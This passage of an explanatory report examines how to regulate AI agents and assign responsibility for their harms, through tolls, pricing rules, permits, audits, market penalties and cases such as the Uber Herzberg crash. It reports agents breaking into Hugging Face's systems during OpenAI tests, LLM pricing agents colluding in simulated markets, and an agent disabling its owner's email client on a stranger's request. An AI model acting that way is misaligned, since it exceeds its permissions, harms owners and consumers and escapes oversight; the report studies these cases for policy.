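If the regulator expects the precaution to cut the risk to 1%, but it only cuts it to 4%, every firm spends 2 to prevent an expected harm of 1. A uniform rule also ignores differences between firms. An agent that can order ten boxes of gloves at a time does not need the same checks as one that can empty a warehouse. Officials can ask for information, but firms have reason to present their agents favourably, and METR saw OpenAI's records only because OpenAI gave it access.

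This objection has no complete answer. It is a good reason to leave precautions to firms that could pay for the harm and would probably be sued. It is weaker in other cases, because a firm that knows its risks may still ignore them if others will bear the loss.

Rules also go out of date. By late 2026, this would already have happened to a rule based on how the models in the Köbis experiments responded to warnings. Even the basic terms are changing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told the US government to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where legally possible, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. A rule about results, such as a ban on entering other people's systems without permission, will last longer than one about a particular kind of model, but it creates uncertainty because firms must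 work out for themselves how to comply.

Established companies may turn regulation to their advantage. They can afford lobbyists, and may welcome a requirement that their rivals cannot meet. A £2 million audit is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue but could bankrupt a start-up. If regulation leaves three suppliers of agents instead of ten, customers may pay more and have less choice. Lawmakers often exempt small firms for this reason. But as the judgement-proof example shows, small firms may have the weakest incentive to take care, so an exemption can protect competition but reduce safety.

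Regulation can also keep useful agents off the market or delay their arrival. If the law in the Fernandes simulation allowed only utilitarian agents, nobody would buy one, and average wealth would stay at 149, when human-conscious agents could have raised it to 170. If a permit for a safer driverless car takes a year, people will die in crashes the car would have prevented, though nobody can say which people. An official who approves a dangerous car will see its victims in the news, and so has more reason to fear approving too much than too little. A regulator can partly meet this objection by counting the benefits it delays as well as the harm it prevents, and by not regulating minor risks.

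Finally, existing law may be enough. Breaking into computers is already a crime, and a shop that deceives its customers is responsible whether a person or a program wrote the advertisement. British governments largely took this view for several years. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how ministers relied on existing regulators to oversee AI where people used it. In a 2022 policy paper, the government asked those regulators to focus on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones, and to prefer guidance or voluntary measures to new burdens.

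This approach uses people who already know their industries, and it can be quick. PYMNTS reports that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October 2026 to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. But a bank supervisor can only tell banks to protect themselves, because it does not oversee the developer whose agents might attack them.

The British government admitted in 2021 that separate regulators could contradict one another or impose overlapping duties. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, concern grew that regulating only the uses of AI was not enough. The government elected in 2024 promised to close this gap, but Ritchie and colleagues found that it had not yet done so. Existing law is the easiest answer where an authority already covers the harm and has power over whoever can prevent it. It offers little help where agents collectively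 slow a city's traffic without breaking a rule.

### The White House accord

Voluntary commitments may offer some of the benefits of regulation without its rigidity. The most prominent example is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia.

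The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord's main terms. Each company promises "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and to keep them from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The signatories add that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

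*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the case for the commitment. Cato likes that companies can choose their auditors without government licensing and adapt their controls as the technology changes. An audit might find a fault before anyone is hurt, and could later help a court distinguish negligence from an accident. Cato also thinks a public promise might be enforceable, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, could act against a company that broke it.

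The last point matters most, because the accord provides no penalties. PYMNTS points out that companies need not publish the audit results, and Business Standard notes that there is no common auditor or testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes part of the bargain as "police yourselves". Under Bovens's definition of accountability, the companies will have to explain their conduct to an auditor who can judge it, but any consequences depend on their own boards or on an untested kind of FTC case.

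Cato also has doubts about the accord, which does not define "robust" or name anyone to decide what counts. A new company that never signed may owe nothing unless courts come to treat the accord as the normal standard of care, and smaller companies had no say in a standard that may one day govern them. The accord also does not limit what the government can do to a signatory. Its vagueness can leave the public poorly protected, and Cato fears that officials could use it to punish companies they dislike, for instance through export controls that shut their models out of markets.

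CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They also committed to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. These dates make the promises easier to check, but two months after the signing the companies were still promising to set up the controls, so there was little evidence of whether the controls worked.

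The accord addresses a real weakness, since a team with the authority to stop OpenAI's test after the June alarm, and a board committee asking about it, might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI already had reason to want its agents under control, and the signatories are large companies that could pay for most ordinary accidents. The accord doesn't cover firms that couldn't, such as the one with assets of 10. It also wouldn't move the courier's van off the school road, because the van's software works as the firm intended.

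## Charges, rules, permits and sanctions as means of regulation

A charge could move the courier's van off the school road without anyone suing. If the city collects £3, the cost of the harm, each time a van passes the school at closing time, the firm's agent takes the main road. The city has to estimate the harm a van does, but it doesn't need to know anything about the firm's costs or software. If one van has an urgent delivery for which the main road would cost the firm £10 more, the agent pays the charge and sends the van past the school. This is also the better outcome for society, and a ban would have prevented it.

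### A toll on the narrow road

In the two-road example, all the cars end up on the narrow road and every trip takes 60 minutes, whereas an even split would bring the average down to 45. A toll can produce that split. To find its size, suppose that a share x of the cars is on the narrow road, where each takes 60x minutes. Together they contribute x · 60x = 60x² minutes to the average trip. As more cars join, this contribution grows at the rate

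d(60x²)/dx = 120x = 60x + 60x

Half of this is the joining car's own travel time, which its agent already takes into account. The other half is the delay the car causes to those already there, which the agent ignores. The toll should equal the ignored half. At the even split, x is ½, so the toll should be worth 30 minutes of a passenger's time, or £6 if passengers value their time at £12 an hour.

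With this toll, the narrow road costs a passenger the equivalent of 60x + 30 minutes, while the wide road still costs 60. The two are equal when x = ½. If more than half the cars are on the narrow road, it costs more than the wide one, so some switch to the wide road. If fewer than half are on it, some switch to the narrow road.

Passengers gain nothing from the toll until the city spends the money. Those on the wide road still travel for 60 minutes, and those on the narrow road travel for 30 and pay a toll worth another 30. The whole saving, an average of 15 minutes per car, turns into revenue. With 1,000 cars, 500 pay £6 each and the city collects £3,000. If it gives £3 back to every passenger, each is better off by the equivalent of 15 minutes. The refund has to go to passengers on both roads, because a refund only for those who paid would cancel the toll.

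*Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies taxes and subsidies that add up to zero and leave no agent worse off than before. It shows how a regulator could use them to steer selfish agents to the best outcome that meets both conditions. The regulator has to observe what every agent does and adjust the payments as they respond. Requiring that no agent loses can also rule out the outcome with the highest total welfare. Moreover, the paper's measure of welfare covers only the agents in the game. If those agents are all sellers, a scheme that maximises their total payoff would set prices as a cartel does, at the customers' expense.

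On the two roads, a toll of roughly the right size achieves most of the possible saving in travel time. At half the correct toll, three quarters of the cars use the narrow road and the average trip takes 48.75 minutes, which is three quarters of the possible saving. A toll 50% too high gives the same average. But the effect of setting the toll wrong depends on how the road clogs. For any road, the correct toll is the amount of traffic multiplied by the rate at which extra traffic slows everyone down. On the road that takes 60x¹⁰ minutes, it is worth about 55 minutes and would bring the average trip down to 17 minutes. A toll worth 30 minutes would leave the average at 32. So a road authority has to know how quickly delays grow as a road fills up, which may vary with the hour and the weather.

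### Charging for distance or for time

A charge can also make the problem worse if it falls on the wrong thing. Charging driverless cars for each kilometre might seem a natural way to discourage empty trips, but the cars that cruise instead of parking cover very few kilometres when they sit in traffic jams. Suppose the charge is 20 cents per kilometre. On Millard-Ball's figures for San Francisco, an hour of cruising would then cost:

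| Speed | No charge | 20 cents per kilometre | $3 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 km/h | $1.98 | $4.78 | $4.98 |
| 2 km/h | $0.48 | $0.88 | $3.48 |

The distance charge makes cruising at normal speed more expensive than the average parking fee of $2.94 an hour, but cruising in a jam still costs less than a third as much as parking. The charge also increases what an owner saves by cruising in a jam instead of at normal speed, from $1.50 to $3.90 an hour. A charge for time makes parking cheaper than cruising at either speed.

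Millard-Ball proposed charging for the time a car occupies public road space, whether moving or parked, and adding a charge for distance or energy use to cover other harm. Waymo would then pay for the kerb space its idle cars now use for free. The city would need to know where every car was and for how long, which raises privacy concerns when the cars are privately owned. Cars might also wait just outside the charging zone and clog the streets there.

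### Cars that take other people's delay into account

A regulator could require a car's routing agent to count the delay the car causes as a cost, instead of charging for that delay. The agent would then choose routes as though it faced the toll, but nobody would pay. If a fifth of the cars in the two-road example have such altruistic agents, those cars all take the wide road, the remaining cars need 48 minutes on the narrow road, and the average travel time falls from 60 minutes to 50.4. If half the cars have them, the average reaches its minimum of 45 minutes.

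But the passengers in the altruistic cars still travel for 60 minutes, while everyone else gets home sooner. Few people would choose such a car, for the same reason that nobody in the Fernandes simulation bought a utilitarian agent. Their use would have to be compulsory, or the city would have to compensate the passengers.

Real road networks have more than two routes, and human drivers change routes when traffic changes. In *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, Yi and Wei (2026) worked out what happens when altruistic cars share a network with drivers who minimise their own travel time. They assume that every road slows down as it fills, so their results do not cover the wide road, which always takes 60 minutes, but the example works in the same way.

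Altruistic cars never increase total travel time if every trip passes through the same points in the same order and drivers choose only between parallel roads from one point to the next. Under the standard travel-time formula that Yi and Wei use, altruistic cars make no difference if all the routes would take equally long when empty, because altruistic and selfish agents then rank the routes in the same order.

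Traffic can get worse when altruistic cars move to a slow route that no human driver uses. In one of Yi and Wei's examples, with times read as minutes, the routes in use take about 13.9 minutes and an empty direct road takes 18.3. Moving a car to the direct road would reduce total travel time if nobody reacted. But human drivers react to the space it leaves, and some switch to the route where each car delays the others most. The altruistic car loses 4.4 minutes and saves everyone else slightly less than that in total. Total travel time keeps rising until about 5% of the cars are altruistic.

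The damage in this example is only about 0.1% of total travel time, based on the road times that Yi and Wei list, but it shows that a regulator cannot judge a routing rule without knowing the local roads. Yi and Wei cite earlier work by Brown and Marden, who proved that any rule designed without regard to the layout of the network will make some networks worse if it improves others. A regulator would not need to put all the altruistic cars under central control, however. As long as each road slows at a steady or increasing rate as it fills, a single controller minimising total travel time would reach the same result as cars that chose separately.

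### Rules about pricing software

A charge on high prices would be harder to set than a road toll, because a competition authority can rarely tell what the competitive price would have been. Authorities have instead regulated how firms set prices. The leading example concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents every day to landlords across the United States. Newsday notes that landlords do not have to follow the recommendations.

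The Department of Justice alleged that RealPage's software used confidential information from competing landlords, and that some of its features limited rent reductions and aligned prices among competitors. It also alleged that RealPage hosted meetings where competing property managers shared sensitive information. RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025. Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* that a federal judge approved it in May 2026.

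Under the RealPage settlement, the software may use only the landlord's own data and public information when it recommends a rent for a particular flat, as Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement* explains. RealPage may also train the underlying models on other landlords' confidential data, but the Department of Justice (2025) told the court that this data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from leases still in force. Most leases last a year, so the training data shows how the market behaved in the past rather than what rivals are charging now.

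RealPage paid no damages in this settlement and admitted no wrongdoing. Common Dreams quotes the company's claim that the terms "bless the legality" of changes it had already made or planned. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, objected that "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" The federal deal did not end the other cases. Renters won about $360 million in settlements with dozens of landlords in October 2026 (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). Several states are pressing their own claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

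It is unknown whether the restrictions will lower rents. RealPage's lawyer told ProPublica that its use of data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Prosecutors described a landlord that raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. Neither claim is strong evidence of the software's effect without a comparison with similar landlords that did not use it.

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. The definition makes no exception for public data, so it avoids Hepner's objection. The law forbids anyone to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce another firm into adopting the recommended price. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because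 a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently.

Neither measure clearly covers the sellers in the collusion experiments. Their agents watched each other's public prices, as petrol stations do, without pooling confidential data, making an agreement or coercing anyone. When Keppo and colleagues hid a rival's past prices from one seller, the price rise fell from 22% to 7%, but a regulator could not easily hide prices that customers need to see. Two firms that set prices with the same LLM might count as sharing an algorithm under the California definition, but a plaintiff would still have to show an agreement or coercion.

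### Telling agents not to collude

A rule could also require firms to instruct their pricing agents to compete. This would cost almost nothing, and an inspector could check compliance by reading the instructions. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested a similar idea with two sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1 in the market that Fish and colleagues had used, and measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

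With the wording that had produced the highest prices in the earlier study, the sellers averaged 0.57 on this scale. When Garra added a warning that the market was monitored, the average fell to 0.24 and the price fell from $1.73 to $1.58. The competitive price was $1.47, and prices stayed above it in six of the seven runs. With the other wording, which mentioned that lower prices could sell more units, the sellers charged slightly less than the competitive price before the warning, and the warning raised their average a little.

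*Institutional AI* found less benefit from a written rule. In its simulated market, two firms run by LLM agents decided how much of two products to make. The firms could collude by dividing the market, each concentrating on one product. The share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50.0% to 44.4% under a fixed text forbidding collusion, but with 90 runs of each kind, the difference could be due to chance. The effect also varied between models. On a scale from 0 to 4, average collusion between two Grok-4 Fast agents fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but between two GPT-5 Mini agents it rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

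The two experiments used different markets, models and text, so their results do not contradict each other. Garra's result is the weaker evidence because it comes from one model and seven runs for each wording. Together, the experiments suggest that a regulator could require such instructions as an easy precaution but should not assume that they work. A firm could also include the required sentence but word the rest of its instructions to encourage high prices.

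### Permits before use

A permit requires a developer or deployer to show that a system is acceptable before putting it to use. The European Union's AI Act comes close to this for systems it classes as high-risk. A legal summary on Mondaq lists the areas these systems cover, including critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products is also classed as high-risk.

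Anyone who supplies such a system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The supplier must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets these requirements. For most of the standalone systems, the supplier carries out this assessment itself, so it is only loosely a permit. An outside body takes part mainly when the AI is part of a product that already needs independent approval, as many medical devices do.

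These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so there is no evidence yet about whether they reduce harm. Some countries have already added penalties. In Italy, it has been a crime since 30 September 2026 to deliberately leave out the required safeguards or human oversight if doing so endangers life or safety.

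The duties suit the benefits office well. Its agent decides on an essential public service, so the office would need logs of the rejected claims and someone able to overrule the agent. A risk assessment might also lead someone to ask what happens to an applicant who forgets a payslip. But officials overseeing the agent need enough time to review its decisions. An official who must approve 60 decisions in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, and may soon approve them unread.

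Permits are less useful against harm that appears only after approval or outside ordinary use. A petrol station's pricing agent is not on the list of high-risk uses. Even if it were, it might set sensible prices when tested alone, because collusion depends on how a rival's agent responds. After approval, the deployer can also change the agent's set-up, which Bichler and colleagues found can matter as much as the model. A permit that a developer needs only before selling a system would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, since most of the agents that attacked it ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released.

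### Audits during use

An audit examines what a system does once it is running, so it can catch some of what a permit misses. At the benefits office, appeals reveal only three of the 30 errors that the agent makes each day when it rejects incomplete claims unread. An auditor who rereads ten randomly chosen decisions from a day's 60 should find about five errors, and the chance of finding none is less than one in 1,000. The auditor needs access to the files and enough knowledge of benefits law to recognise a wrong decision, but does not need to understand the model.

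Sampling is much less effective at catching rare and serious failures. Suppose an agent breaks into another organisation's system once in every 10,000 tasks. An auditor who examines 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no break-ins. If customers give the agent a million tasks a year, it will break in about 100 times. Auditors can improve their chances by looking for warning signs, such as attempts to reach systems outside the task, or by testing the agent in situations that tempt it to cheat.

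When several agents cause harm together, as in the 2010 flash crash, one firm's records are not enough for an audit. An auditor hired by one firm has no right to see its competitors' records, so a public authority would have to collect them. An audit also changes nothing unless somebody acts on the findings. For example, an audit might confirm that the courier's agent sends vans past the school every afternoon, but the firm already knows this and is happy with it.

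### Penalties inside the system

Whoever runs a shared system, such as an online marketplace or a stock exchange, may be able to penalise an agent while it is operating there. A penalty deters collusion if

p × S ≥ G

where p is the chance that the operator detects the collusion and imposes the penalty, S is the size of the penalty and G is the gain from colluding. In the petrol station example, high prices bring each station an extra £4,000 a week. If the operator detects this in one week out of ten, the penalty must be at least £40,000. A fine of £5,000 would only be a business expense.

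*Institutional AI* tested such penalties in its two-product market. A monitoring program checked for signs that the firms were dividing the market. The penalties started with a warning, then rose to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a firm's profit for the round. As a last resort, the program could suspend a firm from the market for several rounds. A firm that returned to competing could earn credits that reduced its fines. The experiment used three models, in both matching and mixed pairs.

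| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Collusion fell in all six pairings. Over 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but suspended firms only 12 times. The first penalty usually came around the fifth round.

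Some of the improvement may reflect how the experiment measured collusion. The program imposed penalties when production became too concentrated or too specialised, and the researchers scored the outcome on the same two features. A pair of agents that kept prices high in some other way could have avoided both the fines and a bad score. The firms under enforced rules also received a notice every round about what the program was monitoring and how to return to good standing, so better information may explain part of the difference.

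Garra's experiment helps with the second doubt, because he also tested a penalty that the agents were not told about. It reduced the profit reported to them whenever prices stayed above the competitive level, and it grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. The average on his scale fell from 0.57 to 0.08, lower than with the warning, and the agents' written plans showed no clear sign that they had detected a penalty. This suggests that penalties can change prices without being explained to the agents. But the penalty formula used the competitive and monopoly prices, which Garra could calculate because he had designed the market. A real authority would have to estimate them, and if it set the competitive price too low, it would penalise firms for competing.

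Adding a third seller reduced prices even more. The third seller chose its prices at random around the old competitive price, yet the two LLM sellers ended up below the new competitive price in all 14 runs. Adding a seller avoids the need to calculate a penalty, but somebody has to run a real business that sells the product.

Suspension could also help with judgement-proof firms, because even a firm that cannot pay a fine loses its income if the marketplace shuts it out. Suspension works only while the firm wants to stay in that market and cannot return under another name.

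### How large an incentive should be

Stronger incentives are not always better for society, because rewards and punishments use up resources. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) calculated which level of incentive gives the highest social welfare, defined as everyone's payoffs minus what the institution spends. In the simpler of their two games, a player can give up an amount *c* to give another player a larger benefit *b*. Players tend to copy those who are doing better, so cooperation tends to die out without an incentive. The institution can spend money on each cooperator, but only a share *a* of it reaches them.

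For rewards that lose part of their value on the way, the best amount is either zero or close to

[c + b/(N − 1)] / a

where N is the number of players. The top line is what a player gains by not cooperating, so the reward should roughly cancel that gain. If c = 1, b = 2, N = 100 and 80% of each reward arrives, the target is about 1.28 per cooperator. With a much smaller reward, refusing to cooperate still pays better. With a much larger one, the institution pays more than it needs to for the same behaviour. The best reward is zero when players hardly respond to differences in payoffs, and it jumps to near the target once they respond strongly enough. Software that maximises profit probably belongs in the second group, though Nguyen and colleagues did not test LLM agents.

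Punishment did worse than rewards in the model. The best amount of punishment was often zero, and Nguyen and colleagues obtained a positive amount by using a benefit 25 times as large as the cost of cooperating. By their formula, if there are 100 players and the two methods are equally efficient, rewards produce more welfare than punishment as long as at least about 9% of the money spent on rewards reaches the cooperators.

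This result should not deter a city from using tolls or fines. In the model, the institution pays to punish and the punished player's loss benefits nobody, so both count against welfare. A fine or toll moves money to the government, which can return it, as in the two-road example. The finding applies better to suspensions, which destroy income without creating revenue. The model is also demanding for the regulator, which must be able to tell cooperators from other players. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, assumes that the institution knows exactly how many players are cooperating.

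### Matching the instrument to the harm

The table sets each instrument against the three ways in which agents can cause harm.

| Instrument | The agent serves its principal at others' expense | The agent pursues a goal nobody intended | Several agents cause harm together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | Works well if the regulator can measure the harm, as with tolls | Gives the principal more reason to look for the fault, but does not find it | Hard to set for prices, because the competitive price is unknown |
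| Required design | Makes the agent count outsiders' losses, at the principal's expense | Can replace a poor score, if someone knows a better one | May backfire when others react, as on some road networks |
| Conduct rule | Works for clear wrongs such as deceiving customers | Agents may break it, as in the Hugging Face attack | Covers shared data and agreements, but hardly covers agents that only watch public prices |
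| Permit | Helps only if the assessment considers outsiders | Can reveal a bad score before use | Misses harm that appears only when agents interact |
| Audit | Can identify the losers, but leaves the incentive unchanged | Finds frequent errors and misses rare ones | Needs records from all the firms involved |
| Penalty inside the system | Works if the operator can see harm to outsiders | May teach the agent to avoid detection | Cut severe collusion from 50% to 6% of runs in a simulated market |

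## Why responsibility for an agent's act is hard to place

A city can charge the courier firm for its van's route without deciding whether anyone did wrong. Blaming someone requires more, because it is unfair to blame people for something they could neither foresee nor prevent. When an autonomous agent causes harm, it can be hard to find anyone who could have done both.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

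The best-known statement of the problem dates from 2004, when Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

1. People can fairly be held responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. If a machine keeps learning while it is in use, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control its behaviour well enough.
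3. So neither of them can fairly be held responsible for what it does as a result.

With ordinary machines, either the manufacturer or the operator usually has enough control to be responsible. Matthias gives the example of a candle. Everyone knows how a candle behaves, so a man who burns down his house with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that. With a more complicated machine, the operator learns from the manual what the machine will do, and so control passes from the manufacturer to the operator.

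A learning machine has no such manual. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors. Its manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but cannot predict what the lift will do on a particular morning, and the building's manager knows even less.

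Having a person check every decision would restore control, but it would often defeat the purpose of using the machine. One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. If a pathologist were available to check its results, nobody would need the program. Society could also stop using learning machines, but he considers this unrealistic.

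Most LLM agents do not learn in quite this way, because the developer finishes training the model before releasing it. But their behaviour still depends on instructions, stored notes and web pages that the developer never sees, so a slightly different form of the second premise applies to them. The argument depends on nobody being able to predict the agent's behaviour in detail, whether or not learning is the reason.

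### Many hands

Matthias's gap arises because nobody has enough control. Responsibility can also be unclear when many people each have some control. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this "problem of many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Teams write software, often from parts that other teams wrote, and a company's managers decide how to test and sell it. When the software harms someone, each contributor can blame the others.

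Suppose a dangerous machine has four safeguards, each of which independently catches 90% of dangerous situations. Together they miss one in 10,000. One manager removes a safeguard to save money, and the remaining three miss one in 1,000. A second manager removes another, which makes it one in 100, and a third makes it one in 10. Each manager removed one safeguard and left at least one in place, but the first added nine missed situations per 10,000 and the last added 900, because of the order in which they acted. If none of them knew about the others, it is hard to say that the last is a hundred times more to blame than the first.

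Agents increase the number of people and systems that can contribute to an act. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) points out that an agent's behaviour may depend on the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the text the model generates, and what tools and other agents return. An agent can also hire people. On a website called RentAHuman, one agent advertised for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to its user at a club in Barcelona. Krook worries that an agent could divide a crime into errands like this one, so that nobody who runs one knows what it is for.

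### Blame for the nearest human

Someone may still be blamed when responsibility is unclear. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that blame tends to fall on the human operator closest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it.

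Elish drew the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which public attention centred on operators' and pilots' mistakes. A few selected accidents can show that this happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign blame, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

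| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
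| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

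Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if this could still prevent a collision, not just to make one less severe. The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly, and found that its system would have avoided her in 17.

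The driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down for nearly a third of the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

But Uber had also made it more likely that a driver would stop paying attention. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and get worse as the system gets more reliable. This driver had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage, although they had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in less than a year. The division that ran the tests had no dedicated safety manager.

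The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs.

Only the driver faced criminal charges. The local prosecutor's office passed the case to a neighbouring county because it had worked with Uber before, according to a letter from that county's attorney (Polk, 2019). Polk found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part and gave no reasons (Jones Day, 2019). Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. The driver pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads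 guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*, 2023).

### What the crash means for the three accounts

The crash is a poor example of Matthias's gap. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of wrong classifications, but engineers had chosen to discard the tracking record, delay the brakes and switch off Volvo's system. They could have chosen otherwise, since Uber changed all three after the crash and the new software braked in time in its own simulation. Faults are easier to see after an accident, but Uber's cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times. Its drivers regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them to handle this.

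Nissenbaum's account fits much better. Several of the decisions were defensible as long as the other safeguards worked. Delaying the brakes is less dangerous if an alert driver is watching, and relying on one driver is less dangerous if the car can brake by itself. It would be hard to pick out one engineer or manager who deserves most of the blame. But nearly all the people who made these decisions worked for Uber, which could have looked at the safeguards together. The number of people involved is a reason not to blame any one employee too heavily, but it does not excuse the company.

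The outcome also looks like a moral crumple zone, since the person nearest the machine received the only conviction. But this driver had more control than Elish's description suggests. She had time to brake, and she broke a rule she knew. If the outcome was unfair, it was more because the people who had left her alone with a task humans do badly received so little blame than because she was blamed.

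An experiment suggests that this pattern extends beyond Arizona's prosecutors. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car and killed a pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever one had made a mistake, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the human. This supports Elish's claim that a human error can draw attention away from a fault in the machine. But the participants read only short descriptions, and jurors who spend days hearing about switched-off brakes might judge differently.

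### A request from someone other than the owner

Uber owned the test car, wrote much of its software and employed its driver. The parties behind an LLM agent, by contrast, are often strangers to one another, which makes the problem of many hands worse. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several LLM agents their own email accounts and computers, and let 20 researchers spend two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Each agent had an owner who set it up and could change its permissions, but other people could also send it messages.

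In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting the email that contained the secret, so it disabled its entire email client. It did not properly check whether the secret was gone. The agent damaged its owner's set-up to keep a secret for someone with no authority over it.

The owner controlled what the agent could access. The agents in the study had unrestricted access to their computers' command line and could rewrite their own instructions. The owner could have required approval before any drastic change, or limited what other people could ask the agent to do. But the owner had not asked for this change and was the person it harmed.

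The requester controlled the request but not the agent's permissions. How much blame the requester deserves depends on what they expected the agent to do. Asking an agent to keep a secret is less blameworthy than encouraging it to disable someone else's email.

The developers were less directly involved. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to email, files and other tools, with a model from a separate company. The model's developer could train it to be more careful about whose orders it follows, but could not know who owned this agent. OpenClaw's developers could make it easier to verify who is giving an order, but the owner chose the model and permissions. Shapira and colleagues judged that their agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner, so the agents' own judgement could not replace any of these precautions.

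Nobody was wronged here, because the owners had agreed to an experiment designed to find such failures. The agents also resisted some manipulation attempts, including a request to help forge emails, so the case does not show how often an agent would obey a stranger. Outside a laboratory, the owner would have a legitimate complaint but no single company to take it to.

### Replies to the gap argument

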